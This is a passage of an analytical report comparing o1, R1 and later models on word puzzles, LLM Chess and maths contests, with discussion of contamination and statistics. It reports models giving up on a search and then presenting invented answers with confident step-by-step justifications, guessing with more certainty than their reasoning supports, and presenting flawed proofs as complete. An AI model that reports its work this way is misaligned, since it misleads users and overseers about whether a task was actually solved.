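R1 still answered after giving up, sometimes with an answer that had not appeared in its reasoning. In one challenge, the solver has to change the middle letter of a five-letter word to the letter before it in the alphabet, which adds a syllable. R1 tried "cabin" and "bread", wrote that it gave up, and then answered that "penne" becomes "penné", which changes the wrong letter. It still explained the answer in numbered steps and concluded that it met the criteria. According to the transcript, 370 listeners had solved the puzzle.

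In other cases, R1 gave an answer despite noting in its reasoning that the answer broke a condition of the puzzle. One challenge asks for an eight-letter word of three syllables with an I in each syllable but no "I" sound, long or short. The answer is "daiquiri", which 500 listeners found. R1 chose "queueing", which has only one I, and described this in its reasoning as "a stretch".

On 50 challenges, R1 sometimes reached the token limit before it finished reasoning. The brisket puzzle was one of the two worst cases, with five of ten attempts unfinished. When the researchers raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, two of ten attempts still did not finish.

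These failures differ in how much they reveal about generalization. Not finishing is mainly a problem of stopping, so a model could raise its score by learning when to wrap up, without getting any better at puzzles. But failure to finish can explain only a small part of the gap. If R1 would have solved all 50 of those challenges had it finished, its score would rise by 8 points, to 44%. If it had solved them at its usual rate, the gain would be 3 points.

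The invented answers and broken conditions probably lowered R1's score only slightly, because its search had already failed by then and "I don't know" would also have scored zero. They still matter for reliability in the everyday sense, since a reader who saw only the explanation of "penné" would have no warning that the search had failed.

The failed search is more relevant to generalization. The researchers extracted the candidate answers from the reasoning of R1 and of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Once the reasoning reached a certain length, both models stopped producing new candidates and went back over old ones. In one puzzle that no model solved, the solver must name a famous person with three names, where the first and last letters of each name, in order, spell a European city and lake. R1 kept returning to Lugano but judged it unlikely that a suitable person existed. The answer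 is Lulu Garcia-Navarro, an NPR presenter. A model that cannot think of new possibilities on an unfamiliar task is generalizing poorly in at least one respect. It may also simply have had little practice at listing words and names, since mathematics and programming rarely require it.

The evidence does not show whether R1 gives up more often than o1, although Toloka cited R1's giving up as a sign that the models differ in kind. OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, so nobody outside the company could count how often o1 abandoned a search before answering. o1 did give up openly on at least one puzzle, which involves building a square of six-letter words. It claimed the square could not be completed and suggested that the reader verify this with software.

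Later results also suggest that guessing is common among reasoning models. The FlagEval team wrote puzzles in NPR's style and had GPT-4.1-mini review the reasoning behind each answer. It flagged guessing in 34% of attempts by DeepSeek's updated R1-0528 and 43% of attempts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high effort, compared with about 1% for both models on questions from college courses. When they could not find an answer, both models guessed, often with more certainty than their reasoning supported.

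### American knowledge and published answers

R1 may have scored low because it lacked the necessary knowledge. Wu and colleagues describe the knowledge in their puzzles as centred on the United States, and Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research tests the capabilities of AI chatbots on NPR's Sunday Puzzles* notes that the puzzles require a strong grasp of popular culture and English. The challenges mention American cities, films, brands and politicians. o1 also led R1 by 17 points on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. Wu and colleagues compare the result with GPQA and conclude that o1 has much better general knowledge, whereas Toloka draws a different conclusion from the same scores.

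GPT-4.5's score fits this explanation. It is not a reasoning model, but it solved 30% of the problems, almost three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 and only six percentage points below R1. OpenAI had hinted that GPT-4.5 was much larger than its other models, and larger models usually store more facts.

Other results suggest that R1 often failed to use knowledge it had. When the researchers sorted the puzzles by subject, including geography, sport, politics and popular culture, most models did about equally well in each. R1's success at recognizing correct answers is also hard to explain if it simply lacked the knowledge, though recognizing a name is easier than recalling it.

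Repeated attempts are more informative. R1 typically solved 36% of the challenges, but when it tried each one ten times, it found the answer at least once in 62% of them. That is close to o1's score, but the comparison is unfair, since o1 would presumably also have done better with ten tries. More tries also make an accidental match more likely, but a model that does not know a fact will seldom produce it by trying again. Much of R1's trouble therefore lay in finding an answer consistently. This is stronger support for Toloka's claim that R1 was less reliable than for its claim about generalization.

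The gap is not explained by difficulty with spelling either, which might be expected of language models because tokens often contain several letters. Both o1 and o3-mini at high effort did significantly better on puzzles that involve moving or replacing letters than on other kinds, and R1's scores did not vary significantly between kinds of puzzle.

Contamination is harder to rule out because NPR publishes the answers. *NPR SMALL*, a sample of the puzzles on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists challenges from 2012 with their solutions and source URLs. Wu and colleagues think it quite likely that developers trained models on the transcripts. If o1 memorized more of them than R1 did, that would explain part of its lead.

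To check for contamination, the researchers compared each model's accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.129), meaning that one at least as large would appear about 13% of the time if the date had no effect. This is weak evidence against contamination. NPR broadcasts only one challenge a week, so few new puzzles were available, and all the models were tested on the same ones. If those puzzles happened to be easy, they could have hidden a real effect of memorization.

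New puzzles avoid most of this problem. The FlagEval team wrote 39 puzzles in the style of the programme, removed those that were ambiguous or too easy, and kept 19 for its test. It also collected 31 Connections puzzles published from May 2025 onwards. The team ran most models four times on each problem.

| Model | New puzzles in NPR's style (%) | Recent Connections puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
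| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 55.0 | 59.7 |
| o3 | 70.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 72.5 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (one run) | 89.5 | 96.8 |

OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out within six weeks of each other in 2025. On the NPR-style puzzles, o3 leads by 19 points, but with only 19 puzzles the standard error of the gap could be as high as 16 points, so the result agrees with the original benchmark but adds little evidence. On Connections, o3 leads by 41 points with a standard error of at most about 10, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. R1-0528 had overtaken OpenAI's older o1 on Aider Polyglot, but it was still far behind o3 on newspaper puzzles.

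### What reasoning training did for word puzzles

On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 solved 11% of the NPR challenges, while R1, which DeepSeek made by giving reasoning training to V3's underlying model, solved 36%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, solved 18% without it and 45% with it. Wu and colleagues infer that training models to reason about mathematics and code also improves their verbal reasoning.

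Both gains are about ten standard errors, too large to be chance. They are also similar, at 25 points for DeepSeek and 27 for Anthropic. R1 finished nine points behind Claude, mostly because V3 had started seven points behind. By this measure, R1's reasoning training generalized to an unfamiliar kind of problem about as well as Anthropic's did.

The comparison with OpenAI is less favourable to R1. GPT-4o scored 31 points below o3-mini, so it solved at most about 17% of the challenges, even if the gap is measured from o3-mini's best score. If OpenAI built o1 from a model of similar strength, o1 gained more than 40 points from reasoning training. That would suggest that OpenAI's training carried over to these puzzles better than R1's did. But OpenAI has not disclosed which model o1 started from, and a stronger one would make the estimated gain smaller.

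It is also unclear how much of R1's gain comes from training on mathematics and code, because DeepSeek's later training stages added general writing and other tasks. A model that writes out its thoughts can also test more candidates than one that answers immediately, whatever it was trained on. The Claude result is the clearest evidence of this, because the researchers changed only the mode.

The FlagEval results confirm that thinking usually helps on word puzzles. Turning on thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.1 from 33.8% to 55.0% on the NPR-style puzzles and from 45.2% to 59.7% on Connections. GPT-5 went from 8.1% on Connections at minimal effort to 88.7% at low effort, then gained only six more points at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on Connections but hardly changed on the NPR-style puzzles.

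In one model family, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the thinking version scored lower on Connections than the ordinary version of July 2025 (50.8% versus 70.2%), though with 31 puzzles that difference could be chance. The FlagEval team also found that many models with thinking turned off still wrote very long chains of reasoning in their answers, so the label "not a reasoning model" can be misleading.

### Extended NYT Connections

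In Connections, the player sorts sixteen words into four groups of four and has to work out what the words in each group have in common. Many words seem to fit more than one group. Suppose a puzzle contains BASS, PERCH, PIKE, CARP, SOLE, HEEL, TONGUE and LACE. Five of these are fish, but only four are shoe parts. SOLE is both, so it must go with the shoe parts. A solver who takes the first four fish that come to mind may leave the wrong words for every other group.

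Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024) reports that the best language model in November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved only 18% of more than 400 Connections games, and that both novice and expert human players did better than the models.

Toloka took its Connections scores from Extended NYT Connections, a harder version maintained by Lech Mazur that adds trick words belonging to none of the four groups. In the ordinary game, a player who has found three groups automatically knows the fourth, because only four words are left. With the added words, the solver has to justify every group and decide which words to discard.

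o1 scored 70.8 on this version in early 2025 and R1 scored 38.6. Even with only 100 puzzles, a gap of 32 points would be almost five standard errors. The extended game has some features of a novelty benchmark, since the altered puzzles never appeared in the newspaper. But the original groups did, and websites publish the solutions every day. A model that remembers the four groups can ignore the trick words.

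Connections has the same cultural bias as the NPR puzzles, because its groups draw on American brands, slang and television as well as plain vocabulary. Unlike the NPR puzzles, it gives the solver all the words, and the difficulty is finding a grouping that satisfies every condition at once. R1 trailed by a wide margin on both tests, so a weakness in recalling words cannot fully explain its results. But because both tests rely on English wordplay and American culture, their agreement is little evidence of how R1 would handle other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

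By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 96.8 on the extended version. It also solved 30 of the FlagEval team's 31 ordinary puzzles and 17 of its 19 NPR-style ones. Before Gemini 3 Pro came out, high scores on Connections had made the team suspect either contamination or saturation. To find out which, the team collected puzzles newer than those in LiveBench, a benchmark that includes Connections, and the best models at the time scored almost perfectly on them too. Saturation is the better explanation for those models, but the case is less clear for Gemini 3 Pro because some of the team's problems had been on the web for months before its release.

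The FlagEval team then decided to stop updating the text part of its evaluation. It doubted that anyone could still, at a reasonable cost, collect text problems that have automatically checkable answers and distinguish the best models from one another.

Scale Labs runs a benchmark of harder word puzzles, drawn from puzzle hunts and similar events. In its 2026 standings, Claude Fable 5 leads with 39.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36.8%, all at high effort. The margins of error are between 2.7 and 2.8 points, so the test does not separate these three models, but their scores leave plenty of room for improvement.

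## Chess against an opponent that moves at random

A word puzzle needs one right answer, but a game of chess needs dozens of acceptable replies in a row. LLM Chess, another of the tests that Toloka used to compare o1 and R1, grew out of an exercise in an online course, in which two language models played each other. Maxim Saplin, an independent researcher, noticed that neither could win, so he replaced one of them with a program that picks a legal move at random. None of the first 13 models he tried won a single game against it, as Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*

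### How a game works

The random mover has the white pieces and the language model has the black ones. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, describe the rules. A program stands between the model and the board and starts a new conversation for every move, with no record of earlier moves. The model can request three actions:

1. `get_current_board` returns a diagram of the position in chess symbols.
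2. `get_legal_moves` returns a list of all legal moves. Each entry gives a starting square and a destination, so e7e5 advances the king's pawn two squares.
3. `make_move`, followed by a move in the same notation, plays that move and ends the turn.

Most models request the board, then the list of legal moves, and then move. If a reply contains no recognizable action, or the move is illegal, the program reports the error and the model can try again. The model loses if it gives three invalid replies on the same move or reaches ten exchanges without making a move. Otherwise the game ends in checkmate or a draw. It is a draw if, for example, each side has made 100 moves.

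A random mover is a very weak opponent. Stockfish, a chess engine that Saplin set to roughly a beginner's level, won every game in about 29 moves. Winning is harder for language models, partly because a full-length game can require 300 valid replies. They also have to deliver checkmate, not just capture pieces. Saplin reports in *OpenAI o3-mini Tested in LLM Chess* that o3-mini took many of its opponent's pieces early on but often failed to finish the game before the move limit.

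Kolasani and colleagues list 35 models that lost every game because they gave invalid replies. The list includes Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so reasoning training did not guarantee that a model could finish a game.

### The scores in early 2025

Toloka reported these results:

| | o1 | o1-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won (%) | 57.4 | 30.0 | 22.6 |
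| "Illegal moves" per 1,000 | 0 | 4.29 | 52.93 |

The 35-point gap between o1 and R1 is too large to put down to chance. Its standard error is about 10 points, given that o1 played 47 games and R1 played 31. If anything, the table understates o1's lead, because 57.4% is its score at low reasoning effort. At medium effort, it won 82.5% of 40 games. R1's deficit to o1-mini could easily be due to chance.

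The second row's label is misleading, because Saplin defines the figure in *Deepseek R1 vs OpenAI o1* as the number of erroneous replies of any kind. Across the models that Kolasani and colleagues analysed, only 38% of such errors were illegal moves, and in the other 62% the program could not find a valid action in the reply.

R1's mistake rate also depends on how one counts mistakes. Saplin's January article reported 18.63 mistakes per 1,000 moves for R1, while his article on o3-mini reported 52.93 for R1. Both articles evidently describe the same games, since R1's wins, draws and tokens per move are identical. The exact rate therefore means little, though R1 made far more mistakes than o1-mini by either count.

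### Playing strength and following the protocol

A model can fail to win because it plays badly or because it breaks the rules of the interaction. Kolasani and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of games.

| Model | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost by breaking the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, medium effort | 40 | 33 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| o1, low effort | 47 | 27 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
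| R1 | 31 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 67 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, won no games. DeepSeek-V3 rarely finished a game. GPT-4 finished every game without a mistake, but one version almost never requested the board and picked a move from the list without it. Saplin compares that version to a random player, so a low error rate does not show that a model plays well.

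R1 lost 18 games, all by breaking the protocol and none by checkmate. At the end of its games it was ahead by an average of 11 points of material, where a queen counts as 9 and a pawn as 1. It won seven of the 13 games it finished, or 54%, close to o1's 57% at low effort. That comparison somewhat overstates R1's strength, because a long, aimless game gives a model more chances to break the protocol, so quick wins are overrepresented among the games it finished.

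Small error rates add up over a game. Suppose that a single invalid reply lost the game and that a model had the same chance e of making one on every move. Its chance of getting through n moves would be

(1 − e)ⁿ

At R1's rate of 52.93 mistakes per 1,000 moves, the chance of finishing a 40-move game without a mistake is 0.94707⁴⁰, or about 11%. A model with that rate would lose 89% of such games even if its moves were otherwise good enough to win them all. At o1-mini's rate of 4.29, the chance of finishing is 84%.

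Under the real rules, a model loses only on its third invalid reply. If R1's mistakes were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 6,700 moves, but they ended 16 of its games in only about 1,400 moves. R1's mistakes must therefore come in clusters. When it misunderstood what to do on a move, it tended to get it wrong again after the correction. Two more games ended because R1 used up its ten exchanges. Altogether, these failures ended a game on about 12.7 of every 1,000 moves.

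| Failures per 1,000 moves, if each one loses the game | Chance of finishing 20 moves (%) | 40 moves (%) | 100 moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.29 (o1-mini's mistakes) | 92 | 84 | 65 |
| 12.7 (R1's fatal failures) | 77 | 60 | 28 |
| 52.93 (all of R1's mistakes) | 34 | 11 | 0.4 |

Stronger models also have fewer chances to make a fatal protocol error, because they win in fewer moves. OpenAI's later model o3, at medium effort, needed about 20 moves to win. At R1's rate of fatal failures per move, o3 would still have finished more than three-quarters of its games, while a model that played every game to the move limit would have finished about a quarter.

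Kolasani and colleagues tried to separate the two abilities. They had R1 and two copies of a small OpenAI model propose replies, which a model that was better at following instructions combined into one. Every game then ran to its natural end. R1's score, with a draw counting as half a win, rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. o1 scored 78.7% at low effort, so the arrangement closed about two-thirds of the gap between R1 and o1. Neither of the OpenAI models was good at chess alone, so most of the improvement probably came from moves that R1 could already find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had similar trouble with the protocol, rose from 41.9% to 78.9%.

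As with the word puzzles, the evidence is more about R1's reliability than its generalization. At low effort, o3-mini also broke the protocol in 16 of 56 games, but at medium effort it did so in only one of 44. *LLM Chess Leaderboard* now plots the two abilities on separate axes. One shows the win rate, ignoring technical losses, and the other shows the share of the maximum game length that a model completes.

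### Whether chess is a long-tail task

The web has a huge number of chess game records, usually in a notation that lists the moves of a whole game in order, and Toloka notes that OpenAI is known to have trained GPT-4 on chess data. Games presented as a series of separate conversations, each with a new diagram and a choice of commands, are much less common. The random opponent also soon produces positions that sensible players would not reach, which makes memorized games less useful.

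GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, shows how much the format can matter. It continues a text instead of holding a conversation, so Saplin could not test it in LLM Chess. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online ranking based on a different chess test, rates it at 1643, compared with 400 for a random mover, and reports that 99.6% of its moves were legal at the first attempt. The chat model GPT-3.5-turbo is rated at −500 and made legal moves only 48% of the time. The two models may differ in more than their format, but the rating of 1643 shows that a language model of that generation could play decent chess.

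Saplin suspects that familiarity also explains some illegal moves. He saw models choose moves that were not on the list they were given, and thinks they chose a common move code over a similar but rare one. This is a guess from reading game logs, though it fits the idea that models do worse on rare material.

Kolasani and colleagues tested the same game in different formats. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% with the usual diagram and 95.0% with the position in FEN, a standard one-line chess notation that also records a few details the diagram lacks, such as castling rights. xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored about the same with both. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini reached 96.7% and Grok rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. o4-mini played better than Grok but was less robust by the usual definition,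 because its score changed more with the format. LLM Chess is best described as a familiar game in an unfamiliar format, and a low score may come from the format alone.

### Stronger opponents and the 2026 standings

By the end of 2025, o3 at medium effort had won all 48 of its games against the random mover. Saplin writes in *LLM Chess*, the project's documentation, that reasoning models saturated this version of the test that year. He and his colleagues added Komodo Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength, as an opponent.

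Results against the engine give each model an Elo rating. In the Elo system, a player with rating R should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

against an opponent with rating Q. Equal players score 50% each, and a player with a 400-point lead scores 91%. o3 at low effort received a rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for players on the site chess.com. The estimate is rough. After an adjustment for always playing Black, a player of that strength should score about 94% against the engine's weakest level and 46% against level 5, but o3 scored 82% and 72%. Against level 10 it scored 3%.

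Ratings on LLM Chess have since roughly doubled. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 took first place in May 2026 with a rating of 1532, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1511.

Models initially did poorly in other tests with stronger opponents. Ozsvald (2026), in *LLMs vs Chess*, criticized LLM Chess for leaving out the move history and had four models play Stockfish at its lowest setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7 and a DeepSeek model each lost all six games, so the test could not separate them. *ChessArena* (2026) found that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players. The Lichess-based ranking now lists about 20 entries above Maia-1100, led by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 2243.

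The same ranking shows how DeepSeek and OpenAI have compared over time. Models receive the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves, and they lose the game if they attempt two illegal moves on the same turn. The table shows each model at its highest-rated setting.

| Release dates | OpenAI model | Rating | Legal at first attempt (%) | DeepSeek model | Rating | Legal at first attempt (%) |
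|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024, Jan 2025 | o1 | 148 | 92.9 | R1 | −48 | 80.0 |
| Apr, May 2025 | o3 | 1334 | 99.2 | R1-0528 | 104 | 89.7 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 1072 | 99.7 | V3.2, thinking | −55 | 89.7 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 523 | 98.0 | V4 Flash | 920 | 97.0 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1587 | 98.7 | V4 Flash 0731 | 1584 | 99.8 |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 99.5 | V4.1 Flash | 1270 | 100.0 |

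DeepSeek's ratings are very uncertain because each is based on three to 15 games, and R1's −48 reflects little more than its losing all five of its games. The legal-move rates are more informative because each game contains many moves. DeepSeek's models made far more illegal moves than OpenAI's until the end of 2025. By July 2026 that difference had disappeared, and the two companies' models were also level in playing strength. GPT-6 Astra has since moved ahead again, but DeepSeek's newer model has played only three games. o1's record of no mistakes in LLM Chess also looks less impressive here, since about 7% of its first attempts were illegal when it had no list of legal moves to choose from.

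The two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. GPT-5.5 at medium effort narrowly led Gemini 3.1 Pro on LLM Chess in May 2026, but in the Lichess-based ranking it is rated 464, while Gemini at medium effort is rated 2037. The tests' different rating scales cannot explain the reversal, because a change of scale doesn't change which model ranks higher. The missing list of legal moves may explain part of it, since GPT-5.5's first attempts were illegal about five times as often as Gemini's.

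## Competition problems published after a model's release

Unlike LLM Chess, which presents a familiar game in an unfamiliar format, a new edition of a well-known exam keeps the format and changes only the problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), held every winter for strong high-school students, has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that had memorized the 2024 answers would lose that advantage on the 2025 exam, but it would still know the same mathematics and face the same kind of question. A lower score on the new exam is therefore a sign of contamination, as long as the new exam is no harder.

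This check is narrow. Practice on old AIME problems also helps with new ones, so a model can score as well on the new problems as on the old ones and still do badly on a different kind of problem.

### How MathArena tests models on new contests

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, runs models on contests, usually within hours or a few days of the problems' release. According to *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), the researchers copy the problems from the official source, check them for typing errors and run each model with the settings its developer recommends. Each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average. A program and a language model each check whether the final answer is mathematically equivalent to the official one, and a person reviews the cases where they disagree. The public ranking flags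 any model released after the contest.

Closed models need to be tested quickly because a company can update them at any time. The researchers argue that a few days is too little time for a company to train on the new problems.

Equal conditions do not guarantee a fair comparison, however. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) lists several mistakes in its own set-up that lowered scores. The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. On Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that require programming, every model could use its tools up to 20 times per problem. When the researchers raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The old limit had affected closed models less because they followed the instruction to ration their tool use.

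### R1's drop on the 2025 exam

AIME 2025 took place a few weeks after R1's release, and Toloka used MathArena's results to support its claim that R1 generalizes less well than o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 exam and 70.0% on the 2025 exam, while o1 scored 79.2% on both.

o1 serves as a control in this argument. If the 2025 exam were simply harder, o1's score should have fallen too. It did not, so Toloka concluded that R1 handles unseen problems less well.

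The control works only if a harder exam would lower both models' scores equally. An exam with more problems of a type that R1 often gets wrong would lower only R1's score. The set-up also changed between the two years, since the 2024 scores come from the developers and the 2025 scores from MathArena. Published results for the 2025 exam differ by several points.

| Source of the AIME 2025 scores | o1 (%) | R1 (%) | R1's drop from 2024 |
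|---|---|---|---|
| Toloka's article | 79.2 | 70.0 | 9.8 |
| MathArena's later paper | 81.7 | 70.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek's paper | 80 | 75 | 4.8 |

The drop is only half as large in DeepSeek's own test. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a score of 143.7 out of 150 on the 2024 AMC 12, an easier qualifying contest for AIME.

Other models have also scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that one model, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, scored 60.0% on the 2022 exam, 57.3% on 2023, 67.9% on 2024, 52.5% on 2025 and 56.7% on the first paper of 2026. A version with reinforcement learning also scored highest on 2024 and lowest on 2025, a drop of ten points. The 2024 exam may have been in these models' training data too, so their scores cannot show whether it was easier or had leaked.

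*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that four small models DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs all scored lower on the 2025 AIME exam, by 7.5 to 17.2 points. When the researchers repeated the whole test, no AIME score moved by more than 1.4 points. Random variation between runs is therefore a minor concern here, but chance in which problems appear on the exam is a bigger one.

### Whether the drop could be chance

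R1's standard error on each exam follows from the formula for a score on n problems:

- 2024: √(0.798 × 0.202 / 30) = 7.3 points
- 2025: √(0.700 × 0.300 / 30) = 8.4 points
- Difference between the two: √(7.3² + 8.4²) = 11.1 points

The 9.8-point drop is only 0.9 standard errors. If R1's true success rate had stayed the same, a drop at least this large would still occur about one time in five. These standard errors are upper limits because averaging several attempts at each problem removes some of the noise, though not the noise from having only 30 problems.

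MathArena reports a tighter 95% interval for R1, plus or minus 8.2 points. This interval is too narrow for judging how R1 would do on another exam, because MathArena treats the four answers to each problem as independent, as if the exam had 120 problems.

Each side of the comparison would need about 155 problems, or more than five years of AIME exams, for a 9.8-point drop to reach two standard errors.

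### Comparing the models problem by problem

The 2024 and 2025 exams have no problems in common, but o1 and R1 were both tested on the 2025 exam. Only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't help show which is better. Comparing the models on those problems alone removes the effect of an unusually easy or hard exam, which is the same for both.

Suppose that o1 solves 24 of 30 problems and R1 solves 21, a lead of 10 points. If one treats the two scores as unrelated, the lead has a standard error of 11.1 points. Now suppose that o1 alone solved four of the problems, R1 alone solved one, and the models had the same result on the other 25. The standard error becomes

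√(4 + 1 − (4 − 1)² / 30) / 30 = 0.072, or 7.2 points

The lead has gone from 0.9 to 1.4 standard errors. It still depends on just five problems.

MathArena uses a similar method, called a paired permutation test. For each pair of answers to the same problem, the test randomly swaps the two models' results or leaves them unchanged, then recalculates the total difference. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. By this test, 24 of the 51 models on the AIME 2025 list were significantly better than R1, almost certainly including o1, which had the 22nd-highest score. However, the test again counts repeated answers as separate evidence, so it shows only that o1 did better on these 30 problems, not that it is better at AIME problems in general.

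Toloka's argument also requires o1's lead to have grown since 2024. If the two models disagreed on five problems in each year, the growth of 9.8 points would have a standard error of about 10.4 points. Growth of that size would reach two standard errors only with roughly 135 problems a year.

No single contest is that long, so researchers would have to combine several. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) of February 2025 has another 30 problems, on which o1 scored 48.3% and R1 41.7%. The difference is in the same direction, but MathArena's test does not clearly separate the two models on this contest. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena*, a page about the dataset, the project has released models' responses to individual problems, so anyone can attempt a larger comparison.

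R1's successor, R1-0528, soon matched OpenAI's newer model, o3, on AIME 2025, where both scored 89.2%. It nearly matched o3 on HMMT, scoring 76.7% to o3's 77.5%. Both models came out after these contests, so either could have trained on the problems. But on recent Connections puzzles, o3 led R1-0528 by 41 points.

### GSM1k: a fresh copy of a school mathematics test

An earlier study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), used a much larger sample than AIME provides. Its test set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 new word problems modeled on those in GSM8K. People at Scale AI wrote the problems without help from language models, and the company kept the set private.

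The researchers tried to match the difficulty of GSM8K. They asked for the same mix of short and long solutions and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. They then gave people sets of five problems, four old and one new, and offered a reward for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In a 15-minute test, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests. These models are a better control than o1 because they could not have seen the old problems.

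The largest drops from GSM8K to the new test were about 8 percentage points, or about five standard errors given scores near 80% and more than 1,200 problems on each test. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral's family did worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems word for word also tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had memorized some of them.

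Scores barely dropped for leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The researchers think it more likely that a strong model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test. By the same reasoning, o1's steady AIME score does not rule out that o1 had seen the 2024 exam.

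A model can score lower on new problems and still do more than recite. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of them.

### Contamination across exams

MathArena's evidence on AIME covers many more models than Toloka's comparison. Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' scores to control for differences in difficulty between years. If reaching the top 10% of students took a lower score one year than the next, for example, a model of the same standard should also score lower that year. Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded its predicted score by about 40 points. The discrepancies were much smaller on HMMT, perhaps because it is less well known and fewer developers train on it.

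The method assumes that people and models find the same problems hard, but difficulty alone does not easily explain the contrast between AIME and HMMT. However, the researchers define contamination broadly. They include choosing a model's settings, or the version to release, based on its exam score, which can raise the score even if none of the problems appear in the training data.

New problems can also be less new than they look. Using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, along with one HMMT problem. The exam's first problem asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since

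9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. Someone had already asked the same divisibility question on the website Quora.

The matches probably had little effect on the ranking, because they mostly involve the easier problems and Toloka notes that most of the web pages do not contain a correct solution. They still weaken the claim that a new exam eliminates contamination.

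### Written proofs at the 2025 US olympiad

AIME checks only the final number, so a model can earn full credit by spotting a pattern or by faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through AIME, requires written proofs. *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release in March 2025. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experts with national olympiad team experience graded the solutions to each problem on a scale from 0 to 7.

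DeepSeek had calculated that R1's contest scores would qualify it for the USAMO. On the USAMO itself, R1 earned 2.0 points out of 42, and o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation, earned 1.2. Both scores are too close to zero to support or refute the claim that o1 generalizes better.

The graders also found that most errors were logical leaps or unjustified claims. Models checked a few small cases and generalized from them without proof, which often works when only the final answer is graded. Many put a final answer in a box even when the problem didn't ask for one. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the conditions, but gave 2 as its final answer. The models presented almost every solution as complete. Petrov and colleagues attribute some of this behavior to reinforcement learning that rewards a boxed final answer.

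The sharp drop in scores from AIME to the USAMO suggests that the models had been trained to produce final answers and had little practice at proofs. It is not evidence of contamination, because the USAMO problems were harder and were graded differently.

Scores also depended on the grader. The table compares the experts' totals with those o4-mini gave when it had the grading scheme and a correct solution. The first three models were added to the test after the initial grading.

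| Model | Human experts (out of 42) | o4-mini as grader (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| R1 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 |

The researchers found that o4-mini favoured solutions from OpenAI's models. With o4-mini as the only grader, o1-pro would have scored twice as high as R1, which a reader might have taken as a sign of better generalization.

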